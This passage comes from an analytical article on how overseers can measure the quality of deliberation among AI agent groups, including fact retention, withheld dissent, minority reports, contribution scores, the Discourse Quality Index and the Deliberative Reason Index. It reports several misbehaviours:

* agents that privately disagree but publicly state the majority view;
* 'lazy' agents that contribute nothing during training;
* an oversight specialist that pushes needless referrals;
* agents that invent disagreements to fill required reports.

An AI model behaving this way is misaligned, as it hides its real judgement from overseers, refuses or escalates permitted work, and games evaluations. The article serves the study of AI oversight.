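For the group's score, X contains every fact the agents had between them at the start, and Y contains every fact in at least one agent's latest post. If the T1 agents still mention all ten facts at the end, they score 10/10 = 1. The T2 agents mention only the four shared facts, so they score 4/10 = 0.4. This is the first measure that separates the two transcripts by a simple count, though an overseer needs the record of what each agent knew to use it.

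Wan and colleagues ran DelibTrace on 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. The table shows how much of the critical information had disappeared from the group's posts after three rounds. The ranges cover three arrangements, in which agents all read each other's posts, pass messages along a chain, or pass messages along a tree.

| Model | Critical facts lost, moral dilemmas | Critical facts lost, news |
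|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.5–64.7% | 67.8–72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.5–23.3% | 35.1–38.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 21.7–22.8% | 28.3–29.6% |

Some of this loss comes from rewriting alone. GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts when they revised their posts about the news without reading anyone else's, compared with 67.8% in full discussion. Wan and colleagues conclude that interaction amplifies the loss. But the instructions asked for one paragraph per post, which leaves an agent less room for its own facts when it also has to respond to several others. Brevity may also explain part of the gap between models. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 summarised news articles in 87 words on average, while Gemini used 146.

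Mixing different models helped only slightly. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents kept 59.8% of the critical news facts, while a group of three GPT versions kept 35.7%, a difference Wan and colleagues credit to diversity. But when each model in the mixed group discussed only with copies of itself, the three kept 32.2%, 64.8% and 71.5%. The mixed group did only slightly better than the average of these scores, 56.2%.

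The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because people often disagree about which facts are critical. Three people saw pairs of facts and picked the one that mattered to the issue. They matched GPT-5's label 76.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Their agreement with each other was 0.541, compared with 0.947 when they judged which side a post was on. An overseer could have several people settle the list before reading the transcript, then check whether the ranking of groups stays the same without the disputed facts.

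### What retention can get wrong

A fact may have shaped the decision even if an agent leaves it out of a late message. Suppose the T1 agents state all ten facts in the first round, count six for A and four for B, and then each write "Agreed, A." Their final posts contain no facts, so retention falls to 0, even though the agents used everything they knew.

An overseer should distinguish facts that members mentioned and then dropped from facts that they never mentioned, since only in the second case did the others have no chance to hear them. Counting a fact if it appears anywhere in the transcript keeps a brief ending from lowering the score, so T1 scores 1 and T2 still scores 0.4. But this rule doesn't detect when facts are dropped. DelibTrace would find almost no loss under it, because the agents' opening posts contained nearly every fact, even though the agents then stopped repeating them.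 Students in hidden-profile experiments, by contrast, often never mentioned their facts.

Wan and colleagues offer two reasons to think that dropping facts does harm. First, GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining in the group's final posts would seriously mislead a reader in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. That would matter to someone who reads only the final posts, but the agents had read earlier ones. Second, after discussion, the group was wrong in 19.2% of a set of moral cases that people agreed on and that a single model had judged correctly from the full text. Because the single model got every case in this set right, discussion could not have improved on it, and some errors would be likely even if no facts had disappeared. Neither test shows that a particular missing fact changed a decision. An overseer could check this by restoring the fact just before the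 final vote and running the vote again.

Wan and colleagues also score individual agents, but this score has a worse problem because it falls when an agent repeats facts it learned from others. It divides the number of facts found in both an agent's starting set and its latest post by the number found in either, then averages the result over the agents. Each agent in the running example starts with six facts. In T2, an agent mentions only four of them and scores 4/6 = 0.67. In T1, an agent mentions all ten facts, including four it learned from the others, and scores 6/10 = 0.6. The agent score therefore ranks T2 above T1. A better score for each agent would divide the number of starting facts it mentioned by the number it had, which gives 1 for T1 and 0.67 for T2.

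False statements don't affect either score, because GPT-5 checks only for facts on the original list. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent a piece of misinformation, it appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these falsehoods when given the whole article.

### First judgements and hidden dissent

DelibTrace also measures how far the agents' stances differ, using *stance entropy*:

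H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of agents that take each stance. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 when the agents split evenly, 0.92 when three agents split two to one, and 0 when they all agree. Entropy fell steadily over the rounds in the discussions between GPT-4.1 agents, and Wan and colleagues treat this as a loss of diversity. That is a reasonable worry for contested moral questions, but a fall can be a good sign when a question has a better answer. If one of three agents at first favours A and persuades the other two with facts they didn't have, entropy drops from 0.92 to 0.

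Entropy can't distinguish T1 from T2 either. In both, all three agents favour B at the start because they see more facts for it, and they all agree again at the end. Agents can also keep disagreeing without retaining the evidence behind their views. When Wan and colleagues instructed agents to be stubborn, the agents kept their different stances but retained hardly any more facts.

It is more informative to compare each member's judgement before and after the discussion. HiddenBench allows this because, as *BASIS* (2026) describes, each agent decides alone, exchanges messages with the others and then decides alone again. Stasser and Titus used private questionnaires in the same way. For the four transcripts, an overseer who also had the first judgements would see this:

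| Transcript | First judgements | Facts mentioned | Final choice | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T4 | B, B, B | 10 of 10 | A | New facts changed their minds |
| T2 | B, B, B | 4 of 10 | B | Nobody learned anything |
| T3 | B, B, B | 4 of 10 | A | They changed their minds without a stated reason |

Private answers can also reveal dissent that never reaches the transcript. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents for their answer in each round and separately asked them the same question with a promise that no one would see the reply. An agent withholds dissent if it privately disagreed with the majority in the previous round and now states the majority's answer.

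They use a simple model to work out how much withholding a group can tolerate. Suppose only a few agents have the right answer. Let c be the rate at which agents who disagree with the majority withhold their view, and a the rate at which those agents also adopt the majority's answer in private. Let γ be the net rate at which open dissent moves agents towards the right answer. In each round, the number of agents with the right answer is multiplied by

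1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this is more than 1, which happens when c is below the critical rate

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical rate of withholding is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The minority grows by 16% a round if agents withhold 40% of the time and shrinks by 17% a round if they withhold 70% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on hidden-profile tasks. As the theoretical model predicts, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above their critical rate. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. But when the researchers prevented agents from withholding, only one of four language models gained more from discussion. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

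Those groups can fail because agents sincerely adopt the majority's answer. Models that reason at length before answering did this more often, and switching off their reasoning made discussion more useful. They also tended to share the evidence for their own answer and keep contrary evidence private, which is the second bias Stasser and Titus described. An overseer who sees only the public messages would miss this too. Mansuri and colleagues caution that a private answer is just another output and don't claim that it is what the model believes.

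Another option is to assign someone to disagree. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. Results with similar techniques suggest the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. An agent in T2 assigned to argue against B would at least have had a reason to mention its two facts for A.

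### A procedure that records dissent

An overseer could require the group to follow a procedure that records who disagreed, instead of reconstructing this later. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) proposes one called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI). One AI agent defines the problem, a second explores options, a third challenges them and a fourth combines the results. Each agent first submits a proposal privately. The system groups the proposals into at most five options, which the agents challenge, revise and score. If no option wins clearly after two rounds, a fixed rule picks one.

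Agents have to label each contribution as one of 14 acts, which fall into six families:

- Orienting: frame, clarify, reframe
- Generating: propose, extend, or start a separate session on part of the problem
- Criticising: ask, challenge
- Integrating: bridge two ideas, synthesise, or bring back the result of a separate session
- Handling evidence: ground a point in evidence, update one's own position
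- Deciding: recommend

The labels make a transcript easier to check. T2 would contain no "ask", "challenge" or "update" labels. Questions and withdrawals, which are hard to label true or false, get their own categories. But the agents choose the labels themselves, and Prakash notes that even an agent whose job is to challenge may soften its objections over time.

Each session ends with a record of the chosen option, the reasons for it, unresolved objections, next steps, and conditions for reopening the decision. The record also includes a *minority report* with the dissenters' reasoning. A group that buys pump A might agree to reopen the question if the supplier stops making spare parts. An overseer can assess such a condition on the day of the decision, without waiting to see how the pump performs.

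Prakash compared DCI with four alternatives on 45 tasks. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without being told which system had written it. The table covers DCI, a single agent, and an unstructured debate among four agents.

| Type of task | Tasks | DCI | Single agent | Unstructured debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden profile | 5 | 9.56 | 9.25 | 9.03 |
| Late evidence | 5 | 9.24 | 9.60 | 8.45 |
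| Risk analysis | 5 | 8.48 | 8.85 | 7.83 |
| Competing positions | 5 | 8.15 | 8.87 | 8.24 |
| Policy | 10 | 8.55 | 8.82 | 8.03 |
| Software architecture | 10 | 8.13 | 8.73 | 5.78 |
| Routine | 5 | 5.39 | 7.88 | 8.58 |
| All | 45 | 8.24 | 8.84 | 7.75 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, DCI beat unstructured debate by 0.95 points (95% interval 0.41 to 1.54). About three-fifths of that advantage comes from the ten software tasks, where debate did very badly. DCI scored slightly below debate on tasks where reasonable people would disagree, which is where a record of dissent should help most. Over all 45 tasks, DCI led by 0.49 points, which could be due to chance.

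The hidden-profile score of 9.56 is the highest any system got on any type of task, and 0.31 above the single agent's. But the single agent had the full problem, and in Prakash's published pseudocode every DCI agent also receives the same problem. So it is doubtful that any agent held facts the others lacked, as in T2. The judge also scored the quality of the written answer, not whether the group found the best option.

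Overall, DCI scored 0.60 points below a single agent and used about 62 times as many tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It also listed fewer risks (4.3 per task versus 10.5) and fewer objections (3.8 versus 7.3). Removing the roles, the labelled acts or the rules for reaching a decision did not lower its scores, although Prakash ran these versions on only 25 tasks. The experiment can't show which part of the procedure helps, if any does.

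DCI wrote a minority report in 98% of sessions and the other systems never did, but only DCI's procedure requires one. At that rate, at least four of the five routine tasks must have had a minority report, and Prakash observed agents inventing tensions on those tasks. A minority report is therefore not good evidence that anyone disagreed. An overseer could check the private first proposals to see whether someone held the minority view before the procedure required a dissenter.

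### What each member contributed

A group can pool its facts well while one member does nothing. The natural way to measure a member's contribution is to remove that member and see what changes. If one agent leaves T1, the group loses two of its ten facts, and the remaining eight are split evenly between A and B. If one agent leaves T2, the group loses nothing, because the other two know everything that agent said. By this measure, no one in T2 contributed any information, and the overseer can tell this without knowing that A is better.

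Removing one member at a time gives the wrong answer when two members know the same thing. If two agents both report a decisive fact, removing either one doesn't change the result, so both score zero. The *Shapley value* solves this by averaging what a member adds over every order in which the members could have joined. Each of the two agents joins before the other in half of those orders, so each gets half the credit for the fact. However, the overseer needs a result for every possible subgroup, which means 8 results for three agents and 1,024 for ten.

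Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, use a method that needs less computation and is inspired by the Shapley value. They hide one message from the model and measure how much the probability of the next message changes. They then average this change over messages with similar meanings from other attempts, so the result depends less on wording.

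Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to pairs of agents that solve mathematics problems, in which one plans and the other carries out the reasoning. During training with an earlier method, the second agent often sent blank messages or just repeated the plan, and its influence fell almost to zero. They call this a *lazy agent* and attribute the problem partly to a formula that divides the training signal by the number of turns. The formula favours short conversations, which are easier to produce when one agent contributes nothing. Across seven tests, these pairs got 52.0% of answers right on average, while a single trained agent got 55.1%. Pairs got 58.4% after the researchers removed the division, rewarded influence and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again.

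An influential contribution may not be a useful one, though. The hunch in T3 changed the whole decision. In Sheshanarayana and Magar's *DiscernBench* (2026), three specialist agents advise a fourth on whether to carry out a request, refuse it or refer it to a higher authority. Removing the specialist in oversight from a group built on the model Phi-4 cut unnecessary referrals from 41.9% to 22.7% and raised accuracy from 59.9% to 66.6%, so that specialist's influence was large and mostly bad. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing the same specialist lowered accuracy slightly, from 66.8% to 64.5%, so an agent's value also depends on which agent it advises.

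The same experiments show that a group can follow a lone dissenter for poor reasons. When one specialist disagreed with the other two, the deciding agent built on Mistral Small followed the dissenter 69.8% of the time if the dissenter recommended referral, but 0.2% of the time if the dissenter recommended carrying out the request. An overseer who checked only whether minority views affected decisions would rate this group well for listening to dissent.

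An agent that contributes little isn't always at fault. If it has no private facts and finds the others' arguments convincing, agreeing may be the best it can do. The overseer can tell such an agent from a lazy one by checking what it knew at the start, and should mark it down if it withheld relevant facts.

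## Measures from the study of democratic deliberation

Counting the facts that members shared is most useful when those facts settle the question. Parliaments and citizens' assemblies often debate questions that facts alone can't settle, so political scientists have developed ways to judge a debate without relying on a right answer. Some measure how people speak, and others measure whether the members' views fit together.

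### The Discourse Quality Index

In *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues turned Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics into a coding scheme called the *Discourse Quality Index* (DQI). Discourse ethics holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect comes to accept its consequences through argument, not pressure. This requires a debate that is open to everyone, in which speakers give reasons, consider the common good, respect each other and look for agreement, and the DQI has codes for all of these. Habermas also requires speakers to be sincere, but Steenbergen and colleagues left this out because coders can't observe what a speaker really wants.

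Coders judge one speech at a time, and an interruption counts as a speech. They consider only the parts that contain a *demand*, which is a proposal about what the group should or should not do. Suppose that the three agents are choosing a pump for a village, and one of them opens T2 with this speech:

> We should buy B. It costs less, so everyone in the village will pay less for water, and it is quiet enough to let everyone sleep. Some of you may worry that it won't last. That's a fair worry, so we could ask for a longer guarantee.

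| Category | Codes | This speech |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: normal participation | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason without a clear link to the demand; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more | 3, for lower bills and quiet nights |
| Content of justification | 0: the interests of particular groups; 1: neutral; 2a: the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: helping the worst off | 2a, for benefits to everyone |
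| Respect for affected groups | 0: only negative remarks; 1: no explicit remarks either way; 2: at least one positive remark | 1 |
| Respect for others' demands | The same three codes | Not coded, since nobody has proposed A |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignored; 1: mentioned but disparaged; 2: mentioned neutrally; 3: valued | 3, for "a fair worry" |
| Constructive politics | 0: the speaker holds to a position; 1: a compromise that belongs in another debate; 2: a compromise that fits this one | 2, for the guarantee |

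The speech gets the top code in five of the six categories that apply, but the speaker knows that A lasts longer and doesn't say so, even while calling the worry about B fair. *Discourse Quality Index* (Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs, 2022) acknowledges that a speaker with high scores throughout may be engaging in "sophisticated cheap talk" to manipulate the discussion. It recommends adding codes for sincerity and for the soundness of the argument. Coders in one project agreed on these codes about 80% of the time, but coders can agree that a speaker sounds sincere even when the speaker isn't.

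The rule about demands also puts T1 at a disadvantage. Coders skip "Does anyone know anything else about A?" because it contains no proposal, and they would probably also skip a plain report that A uses less power, even though these remarks make T1 better than T2.

The code for counterarguments is more useful to an overseer because it can expose a reply that avoids the point. In a 1998 debate on women's issues in the British House of Commons, one member asked whether women weren't in a better position than ever. The member who had been speaking answered that there was no reason for complacency. Steenbergen and colleagues coded the reply as ignoring the counterargument because it didn't address the claim.

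Two of the index's creators independently coded the 56 relevant speeches in that debate and agreed on 91.5% of 504 judgements. A third of those judgements were in categories where every speech got the same code (for example, nobody offered a compromise). Without these categories, agreement was 87%. Cohen's κ ranged from 0.56 for respect towards counterarguments to 0.84 for respect towards demands.

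In the Commons debate, most of the categories that varied rose and fell together, which suggested that they measured one underlying quality. But Bächtiger and colleagues report an analysis of 29 parliamentary debates in Switzerland, the United States and Germany in which sophisticated justification had almost no correlation (0.08) with respect for demands and counterarguments. Politicians who argue in public have good reason to justify themselves at length but little reason to be kind to their opponents. An overseer therefore can't infer how respectful a group is from how well it justifies its positions, or the reverse.

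### Automated scoring

Trained coders are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate this kind of scoring. To build *AQuA*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to rate online comments from 0 to 3 on each of 20 properties, such as justification, relevance and sarcasm. The properties come from a separate coding scheme for German comments, though many resemble DQI categories. AQuA multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and rescales the total to run from 0 to 5.

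AQuA's weights are based on 1,742 comments. Trained coders rated the individual properties of each comment, and crowd workers judged whether it enriched the discussion. Each property's weight is the correlation between the coders' ratings of it and the crowd workers' judgements. Proposing a solution has the largest weight, 0.40, followed by justification at 0.29. Respect has a weight of only 0.01, and asking a genuine question has a weight of −0.07. AQuA therefore measures roughly what ordinary readers value in a stand-alone comment, which differs from what helps a group think.

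AQuA scores questions especially low. Behrendt and colleagues applied it to speeches from Europolis, an event at which citizens from across the European Union discussed migration and climate change. The three lowest scores all went to questions. One participant's question to another about how large the problem of migrant workers was becoming scored 0.94, lower than the 1.25 that a comment with none of the 20 properties would score. An overseer who trained agents on AQuA would therefore teach them not to ask each other for information.

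Some of the weights also rest on very little evidence. Referring to another user's personal characteristics has the third-largest weight, 0.21, although only one of the comments it is based on contained such a reference.

AQuA's agreement with human coders averaged 0.78 on the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every case and flags no others. The average gives common labels more weight, so a model can score well on a rare property such as insults by nearly always marking it absent. Agreement was much lower for sarcasm (0.48) and relevance (0.37).

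In *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, Bosley (2024) had general-purpose language models apply the DQI itself to speeches from the US Congress. The models received the coding rules, the preceding speeches and up to 100 coded examples. The most accurate model gave the same code as the human experts 68% of the time. Extra examples helped in most categories but made some models worse at judging the level of justification.

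Bosley's argument that the models perform as well as human coders is weak. Bosley assumes that an average error of one point is typical of a good human coder, based on a rough conversion from a different measure of agreement. Participation is coded only 0 or 1, so an average error of one point there means getting every speech wrong. Exact agreement of 68% is also well below the 91.5% that Steenbergen and colleagues achieved, though they coded a different debate on slightly different scales. Bosley tested models from 2024, and current ones may be more accurate. Better accuracy would not solve the problem with the pump speech, because a perfect coder would also give it high marks.

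### Meta-consensus and the Deliberative Reason Index

The DQI gives speakers higher scores for seeking compromise, but people may have good reasons to keep disagreeing. *Meta-consensus* is a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options. Two members of a village council could share this understanding and still vote differently. One wants a clinic because she puts health first, and the other wants a park because he puts the landscape first, but each can see how the other's values lead to that choice.

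*Deliberative Reason Index* (Niemeyer and Veri, 2022) describes a way to measure the quality of a group's reasoning. Before and after a discussion, each member rates a list of statements about the issue and ranks the available options. If the group reasons well, any two members should agree about the options about as much as they agree about the statements.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

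DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × Σ |ρ(considerations) − ρ(preferences)|

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between two members' answers, which is 1 if they rank everything in the same order and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The sum covers every pair of members, and a DRI of 1 means every pair agrees about the options exactly as much as about the considerations.

Suppose three council members, Ana, Ben and Cara, must choose between a clinic, a road and a park. They rank four considerations in order of importance:

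- Ana: health, jobs, cost, landscape
- Ben: jobs, health, cost, landscape
- Cara: landscape, cost, jobs, health

Ana prefers the clinic, then the road, then the park. Cara's order is the reverse. Ben starts with the same order as Cara because he has heard that the park will bring hundreds of jobs. During the discussion he learns that it won't, and changes his order to road, clinic, park.

| Pair | ρ, considerations | ρ, preferences before | Gap before | ρ, preferences after | Gap after |
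|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | −1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ana and Cara | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben and Cara | −0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The average gap falls from 1.2 to 0.2, so the DRI rises from 1 − 2 × 1.2 = −1.4 to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Two members had the same first choice before the discussion, and now all three have different ones. The group agrees less about what to do, but its disagreements about that now correspond more closely to its disagreements about the underlying considerations.

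The starting value of −1.4 is outside the range of −1 to 1 that Flechtner gives for the index. The mistaken range goes back to Niemeyer and Veri, who divide by the largest average gap they think a group can have. They put this at 1 for large groups, which gives Flechtner's formula. But two correlations can differ by as much as 2, when one is 1 and the other is −1. In a small group, enough pairs can be that far apart to push the index below −1. This probably matters little for published results, since Niemeyer and Veri report that most observed values are above 0, but an overseer shouldn't treat −1 as the minimum.

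Ben's change of mind resembles a real case that Niemeyer and Veri describe. Twelve citizens in Queensland, Australia, discussed what to do about a rough road through a rainforest. Most already cared about protecting the forest, but misleading arguments in the public debate had led many to favour upgrading the road. Their views on the considerations changed little, but their preferences changed a great deal, and by the end a strong majority wanted to close the road. The DRI rose from −0.02 to 0.49.

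In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) found that the index rose in the vast majority of 19 such forums. How far it rose depended on conditions such as whether participants first spent time on group-building. In two of the studies, control groups answered the same surveys without deliberating, and their scores did not change significantly.

Flechtner cites Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2016) and Knobloch and Gastil (2022) as evidence that respectful, well-run discussions can fail to improve people's reasoning. An overseer therefore has reason to measure conduct and coherence separately.

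Free software such as *deliberr* can calculate the DRI, but the overseer has to survey the members before and after they talk, because a transcript doesn't contain the necessary data. Niemeyer and Veri warn that vague survey statements, which almost anyone can endorse, can produce a high score before the discussion starts.

### AI agents and citizens' assemblies

In August 2026, Flechtner reported a study comparing AI and human groups on conduct, coherence and diversity. In each run, five AI agents discussed a question from a real citizens' assembly. They spoke in random order over two rounds and filled in the DRI survey before and after the discussion.

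Some groups received only a short instruction to deliberate. Others were also told to give reasons, consider the common good, engage with each other's arguments and avoid premature consensus. A third set answered the survey twice without discussion, to show how much the answers would change anyway. The experiment had 1,980 runs, covering 12 topics, 11 model configurations and three conditions, with five repetitions of each combination. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and two configurations mixed models from different developers.

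Flechtner calls the change in DRI, a measure of coherence within the group, the "outcome" of a discussion. The assemblies' questions had no agreed right answers, so the study can't show whether any group made a correct decision.

| Measure | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct (AQuA score) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in coherence (change in DRI) | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Average distance between members' answers, before | 6.5 | 18.8 |
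| Change in that distance | +0.3 | −1.2 |

The AI conduct score covers every AI discussion, while the other AI figures cover only the groups that had the detailed instructions. The human conduct score comes from Europolis, and the other human figures come from 407 participants in the 12 assemblies.

The groups score almost the same on conduct, but this is weaker evidence of similar conduct than it seems, because AQuA gives little credit for respect and penalises questions. Flechtner also finds it notable that the AI scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 against 0.43 for people. But the AI figures appear to be averages over whole sessions of ten contributions, while the human figures appear to be for single speeches. If so, averaging alone could reduce 0.43 to about 0.14.

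The AI gain in coherence was about 30% of the human gain, but neither gain was measured precisely. The AI gain was statistically significant in one test (p = 0.015 after correcting for multiple comparisons), but its 95% interval, which allows for the choice of topics, includes zero (−0.004 to 0.076). It also overlaps with the interval for the human gain (0.026 to 0.196). With only the short instruction, the AI gain was not reliably different from zero.

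The gain was largest, about 0.24, on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Coherence fell on questions about Swiss healthcare reform and a begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner concludes that AI deliberation works better on practical questions than on ethical ones. That is plausible, but no result for a single topic is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

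The agents differed most clearly from people in the diversity of their answers. The agents' answers started about a third as far apart as people's and moved slightly further apart after discussion, while people's moved closer together. The low starting figure is expected, since nine of the 11 configurations used five copies of one model with identical instructions, but even the mixed groups reached only about 9.5. Agents that start so close together have little room to converge, so the small increase may not mean that discussion divided them.

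Flechtner tried to give the agents more diverse views in a pilot study of 60 discussions, using two models and three topics. He sorted real participants' answers into five clusters per topic, had a model describe each cluster's viewpoint, and gave each agent one description. This raised the starting distance from 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure. One reason may be that small clusters counted as much as large ones. On one topic, a cluster of one person and a cluster of 14 were each represented by one agent in every group.

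Coherence did not improve; the estimated change of −0.058 could easily be due to chance. Agents came to agree more about the considerations (+0.066, p = 0.039) but not about the options (−0.008). People on the same topics had come to agree more about both, and more about the options (+0.104) than about the considerations (+0.077). Flechtner infers that the models adjust their values to fit their preferences instead of the other way round.

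The figures don't show this. If the agents' ratings of considerations shifted while their preferences stayed the same, they may have accepted each other's points but not thought them important enough to change their ranking. The instructions may also have discouraged change, because they told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions". In the main study, the survey after the discussion showed agents their earlier answers, which could also have kept them from changing those answers much.

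Flechtner's description of the transcripts may be more useful to an overseer than any of these scores. The agents gave reasons, acknowledged each other and built elaborate policies together, but rarely defended incompatible positions or challenged each other's assumptions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of a view they already shared. The T2 agents behave much the same way.

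### Whether human groups are the right standard

Flechtner treats good conduct, gains in coherence, and diversity as necessary conditions, so a system that fails any of them does not count as deliberating. One could object that AI groups don't have to resemble human groups to reason well. People arrive at an assembly with different experiences and often mistaken beliefs, so discussion has a lot to correct. Five copies of one model may already connect considerations to options in the same way, so discussion has less room to make them more coherent. Flechtner accepts that this could explain the results, but replies that meta-consensus gets its democratic value from the work of reconciling different views, which the agents would then have skipped.

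The reply is convincing when AI agents stand in for citizens. Some of the systems Flechtner criticises simulate public debates or speak for people who are absent. If the agents don't differ as the public does, their agreement is little evidence of what the public would accept after discussion. For agents choosing a pump, it matters much less whether their opinions spread out and converge as people's do. Human convergence isn't always a good sign either, since discussion in Stasser and Titus's experiments brought students closer together around the wrong candidate. An overseer of the agents choosing a pump would learn more by giving them different information and checking whether they used it.

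A group can also be perfectly coherent and still be wrong. Suppose the T2 agents fill in a DRI survey about the four facts they discussed. They rate the facts alike and all prefer B, so every correlation is 1 and the DRI is 1, the highest possible score. A survey covering all ten facts would produce a lower score, because the agents would still agree on B but give different answers about the other six facts, each known to only one agent. But the survey's author would already need to know those six facts.

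## Turning criteria into a score that raters agree on

Each of these measures misses some faults, so an overseer will usually score a deliberation on several criteria and combine the results. The choice of rule for combining them can change which group scores highest. The overseer also needs raters to give the same transcript similar scores, but they often don't.

### Ways to combine criteria

Suppose an overseer scores T1 and T2 from 0 to 1 on the correctness of their steps, the quality of their arguments, their conduct and their use of facts. In this version, the T1 agents make a small slip and are sometimes curt, but they use all ten facts, so they get 0.9 for correctness, 0.8 for arguments, 0.7 for conduct and 1.0 for use of facts. The T2 agents are careful and polite but use only four facts, so their scores, in the same order, are 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.4.

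| Rule | T1 | T2 | Kind of fault it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 0.85 | 0.825 | Faults that good work elsewhere can offset |
| Mean, 40% of the weight on facts | 0.88 | 0.74 | The same, when some criteria matter more |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.36 | Losses at stages that depend on each other |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.4 | One weak part that spoils the whole |
| Pass if use of facts is at least 0.8 | Pass | Fail | Faults that nothing can offset |

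With equal weights, T1 scores slightly higher than T2. If the weight on facts drops from 25% to below about 22%, and the other criteria share the rest equally, T2 scores higher. Few overseers could defend their weights that precisely. Averaging is still reasonable for a fault like curtness, which did no harm in T1 because the agents shared everything anyway.

Multiplying scores suits stages that build on each other. If members mention 80% of their facts, the others understand 90% of those, and the group weighs 75% of what it understood, then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 54% of the facts inform the decision. But the product shrinks as an overseer adds criteria, just as it does when a solution has more steps. Taking the fourth root of a product of four scores corrects for this and gives 0.84 for T1 and 0.77 for T2.

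The minimum suits an argument that rests on one false premise, and it shows what the group should fix, but it is sensitive to rating errors. Suppose a group deserves 0.8 on all four criteria, and each rating is independently equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. The minimum will be 0.7 in 15 of 16 cases.

A pass-or-fail condition suits faults such as inventing a fact. Tim van Gelder, who studies reasoning in intelligence analysis at the University of Melbourne, outlines such a rule for intelligence reports in *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale be like* (2019). Raters look for specific flaws, and a single "fatal" one makes the whole report Poor. The drawback of pass-or-fail conditions is that groups scoring 0.79 and 0.81, on either side of a cutoff, get opposite verdicts although they hardly differ.

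For most deliberations, a sensible compromise is to set a pass mark for the use of facts and take a weighted mean of the other criteria. T2 then fails no matter how polite its agents are, and T1's score drops only slightly because its agents are curt.

### One overall judgement or several

An overseer could also skip the criteria and ask raters which of two pieces of reasoning is better. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, tested this on 279 texts in which teams explained their answers to problems with known solutions. When one text supported a more accurate answer, people recruited online chose it 62.2% of the time. Six people who had taught logic chose it 74.4% of the time, on a smaller set of problems. Guessing would give 50%. Pairs of these experts made the same choice 81% of the time, and pairs of online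 raters did so 71% of the time.

Some of this success may come from raters checking the answers, which the texts could include. The online raters chose the more accurate text 98% of the time on a puzzle about visual patterns, where a right answer is easy to recognise. On a probability problem that teams answered correctly only 7% of the time, the online raters chose the more accurate text 52% of the time and the experts 44%. Longer texts also tended to be more accurate. On the problems that both groups judged, word count had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy, compared with 0.34 for the online raters' choices and 0.41 for the experts'.

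A single judgement makes sense when the overseer only needs a ranking, the raters know the subject, and the criteria overlap so much that separate scores would count the same fault twice. It is also quick, and the experts typically took 14 seconds per comparison, although they had already read most of the texts. Comparing every pair among 100 transcripts would take 4,950 comparisons, but Marcoci and colleagues found that they could skip many by assuming that if text A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

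Separate criteria are better when the group needs to know what to change. They also show why raters disagree. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 AI judges compared pairs of responses. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of judgements about particular attributes. They mostly saw the same qualities but valued them differently. An overseer can settle such disagreements by fixing each criterion's weight in advance.

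### How US intelligence agencies grade analysis

US intelligence agencies have used separate criteria since 2007. Like an overseer, they often have to judge an analysis before anyone knows whether it was right. Congress demanded regular reviews of analysts' reports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It gave the job to a new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, contains nine "tradecraft" standards. In the 2015 version, a report should:

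1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods
2. express and explain uncertainty
3. separate information from assumptions and judgements
4. analyse alternatives
5. be relevant to its readers and address implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how its judgements differ from earlier ones, or that they haven't changed
8. make accurate judgements
9. use visual information where it helps

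Some of these standards are quite specific, such as the one on uncertainty, which defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. In the standard on accuracy, ODNI asks analysts for the most accurate judgement possible from the information available and tells them not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. This differs from outcome supervision, because the T4 group could meet the standard even though its choice failed.

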